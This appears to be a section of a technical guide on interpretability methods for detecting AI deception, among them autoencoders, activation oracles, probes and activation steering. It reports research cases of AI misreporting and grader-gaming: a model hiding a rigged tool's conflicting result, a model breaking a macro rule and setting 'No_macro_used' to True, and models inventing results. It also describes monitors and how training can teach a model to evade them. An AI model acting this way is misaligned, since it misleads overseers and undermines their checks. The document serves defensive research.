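### Concepts that don't fit the task

A sparse autoencoder can give developers a list of the features active at the suspicious tokens. To look for hidden aims, a proposed method called anomalous concept detection would give such a list and a description of the task to another AI system, which would check for concepts that don't belong. If an assistant is booking a holiday, concepts such as aeroplanes and passports are expected, but "bioweapons" would be suspicious. Unlike counting features that were never active on the trusted set, this method compares the concepts with the task.

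One difficulty with the proposal is that a model whose job is to protect people may represent bioweapons to prevent their use. Models may also use concepts that people don't have or can't name. If developers train a model until it no longer triggers the monitor, the model may learn to pursue a hidden aim using only concepts that fit the task.

The proposal outlined a test but reported no results. Researchers would instruct a chat model to end every answer with an animal fact, then check whether animal features become active before the fact appears, for example while the model explains rainbows. At the time, the only suitable autoencoder was for a model too small to follow such instructions. Autoencoders now exist for much larger models, so the test should be feasible.

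False confirmations would be hard to detect by looking for anomalous concepts. The assistant needs concepts such as tasks, errors and success whether it lies about a failed function call or reports it honestly. The method is better suited to detecting hidden side tasks than lies about the assigned task.

### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns activations into ordinary sentences. One language model receives an activation vector and writes a description, and a second is trained to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label what an activation means. However, it doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a false detail can remain if it helps the reconstruction.

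The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, applied the method to a case much like the to-do example. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

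They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 contributed more than one for numbers ending in 92, which supports their account of where the answer came from. The conclusion about intent is less secure, because descriptions can miss things. In another test, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but descriptions of the neighbouring tokens didn't mention this.

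In a different case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite an instruction not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Here the descriptions did indicate that the variable was meant to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader.

### How often the readings are right

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split descriptions from four released autoencoders into separate claims and compared them with the model's input text. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. Another language model, given only the descriptions, still answered classification questions about the text correctly 79% to 86% of the time. An unsupported claim may still be true of the model's internal state, which can include things the text doesn't mention, but these figures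 are a strong reason not to trust individual claims.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a monitor model can identify the true account of an activation. The true account scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than fluent accounts with one, two or four falsified claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is a serious problem for the to-do case, because "the assistant noticed the failure and reported it" and "the assistant noticed the failure and hid it" differ in only one claim.

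Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. They found that such claims were more often true, but they could check only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) comes closer to testing what an investigator needs to know. The researchers wrote 62 tasks that Qwen3-8B could not complete because a tool was broken or information was missing, and kept those in which it reliably invented a result without admitting it. They then looked for signs in the descriptions that the model represented its result as fake, such as "mock license records". Transcripts without inventions met this test about 1% of the time. The signs were about equally common throughout the invented passage, so averaging activations across it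 helped. But results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use the test to compare versions of their method.

They also tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Improving the autoencoder did not improve the results. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, and cite earlier work in which activation tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting the effect of changing a prompt. Developers should therefore rerun the conversation with the changed prompt if they can, instead of inferring the effect from a description.

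An activation oracle, another kind of model trained to interpret activations, answers specific questions about them, such as whether a function call failed. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested oracles on models trained to keep secrets. The oracles identified a secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, and a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10%, and that the oracles sometimes confidently made up answers. Asking an oracle whether the assistant was deceptive also suggests an answer, so an unprompted description that mentions deception is better evidence than a yes to that question.

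Text descriptions seem to help investigators form hypotheses. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises a test in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with text descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

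If the descriptions of the to-do confirmation mention a failed call at most of its tokens and concealment at two, the assistant plausibly represented the failure. Developers still need to test whether it was concealing the failure.

### Probes and changed activations

A probe for failed calls is easy to build because the log supplies the labels. Developers can train it on activations from other conversations and apply it to the confirmation. A high score would be evidence that the assistant still represented the failure. Developers should also compare the deception probe's score on the confirmation with its scores on honest admissions of failure, since the deception probe may respond to any text about failure.

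To test whether a signal affects the reply, developers can strengthen or suppress it and let the model continue. Text descriptions provide one way to do this. Developers edit a description, convert the original and edited versions back into vectors, and calculate the difference Δ. They then add it to the original activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + α ‖*h*‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, and the new rhyme followed the edit about half the time. In another, the system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change to the activations did.

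For the to-do assistant, developers could edit "hide the failure" to "report the failure". If the assistant then admitted the error, and random changes of the same size didn't produce an admission, that would be good evidence of concealment. If the assistant had confirmed out of habit, neither strengthening the failure signal nor suppressing concealment should change its reply. But an unchanged reply could also mean that the edit failed, as it often did with the rhyme. An edit that directly promotes the word "failed" could produce an admission without revealing why the assistant lied.

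Evidence that the assistant concealed something still wouldn't show that it had a purpose in doing so. Developers could test for one by rerunning the case and telling the assistant that the user can see the function's result. If the assistant gives false confirmations only when the user can't check, it probably takes the risk of discovery into account.

### Learning from confirmed cases

If the investigation confirms deception, developers can use the case to train a new targeted probe. One example isn't enough, so they can recreate the failure with different functions, error messages and wordings, and use the log to label the replies. Honest admissions of the same failures should serve as the harmless examples, because otherwise the probe may learn to detect errors instead of deception. Developers should keep some functions out of training to test whether the probe works on new ones.

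Developers can add verified harmless cases to the detector's reference data, taking the precautions described earlier against accepting deception by mistake. They should leave out false confirmations that turn out to be errors, but can use them to train a separate probe for false statements, whatever their cause.

*AdaptiveGuard* tests part of this process on jailbreaks. Its guard model, a small version of GPT-2 that reads user prompts, was tested on 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 familiar prompts. Jailbreaks made up 96.8% of the prompts that the anomaly detector flagged. Combined with the 95.5% recall mentioned earlier, this implies that the detector flagged about 3.5% of the familiar prompts, more than the 1% expected from a threshold at the 99th percentile. The researchers set that threshold on the guard's own training data, which may explain the difference.

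They then updated the guard on flagged jailbreaks, one at a time, and tested it on 50 others of the same type. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard, a larger guard model. The guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall for unsafe prompts, stayed at about 85% on familiar prompts. In another test, a single guard detected every held-out jailbreak after being updated on all ten types in turn.

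This is encouraging for jailbreaks, but learning from deception would be harder. The detector's training data included 17,176 other jailbreaks, while a developer looking for unforeseen deception would have no examples of it to train on.

The researchers also updated the guard only on prompts they already knew to be jailbreaks, so they didn't test the step before an update, which is investigating whether a flagged prompt is actually a jailbreak. A system that learned from every alarm would also learn to block harmless but unusual prompts. Some of the jailbreaks were in Zulu or code, but the tests included no harmless prompts in either, so the updated guard may have learned to treat any prompt in Zulu or code as unsafe.
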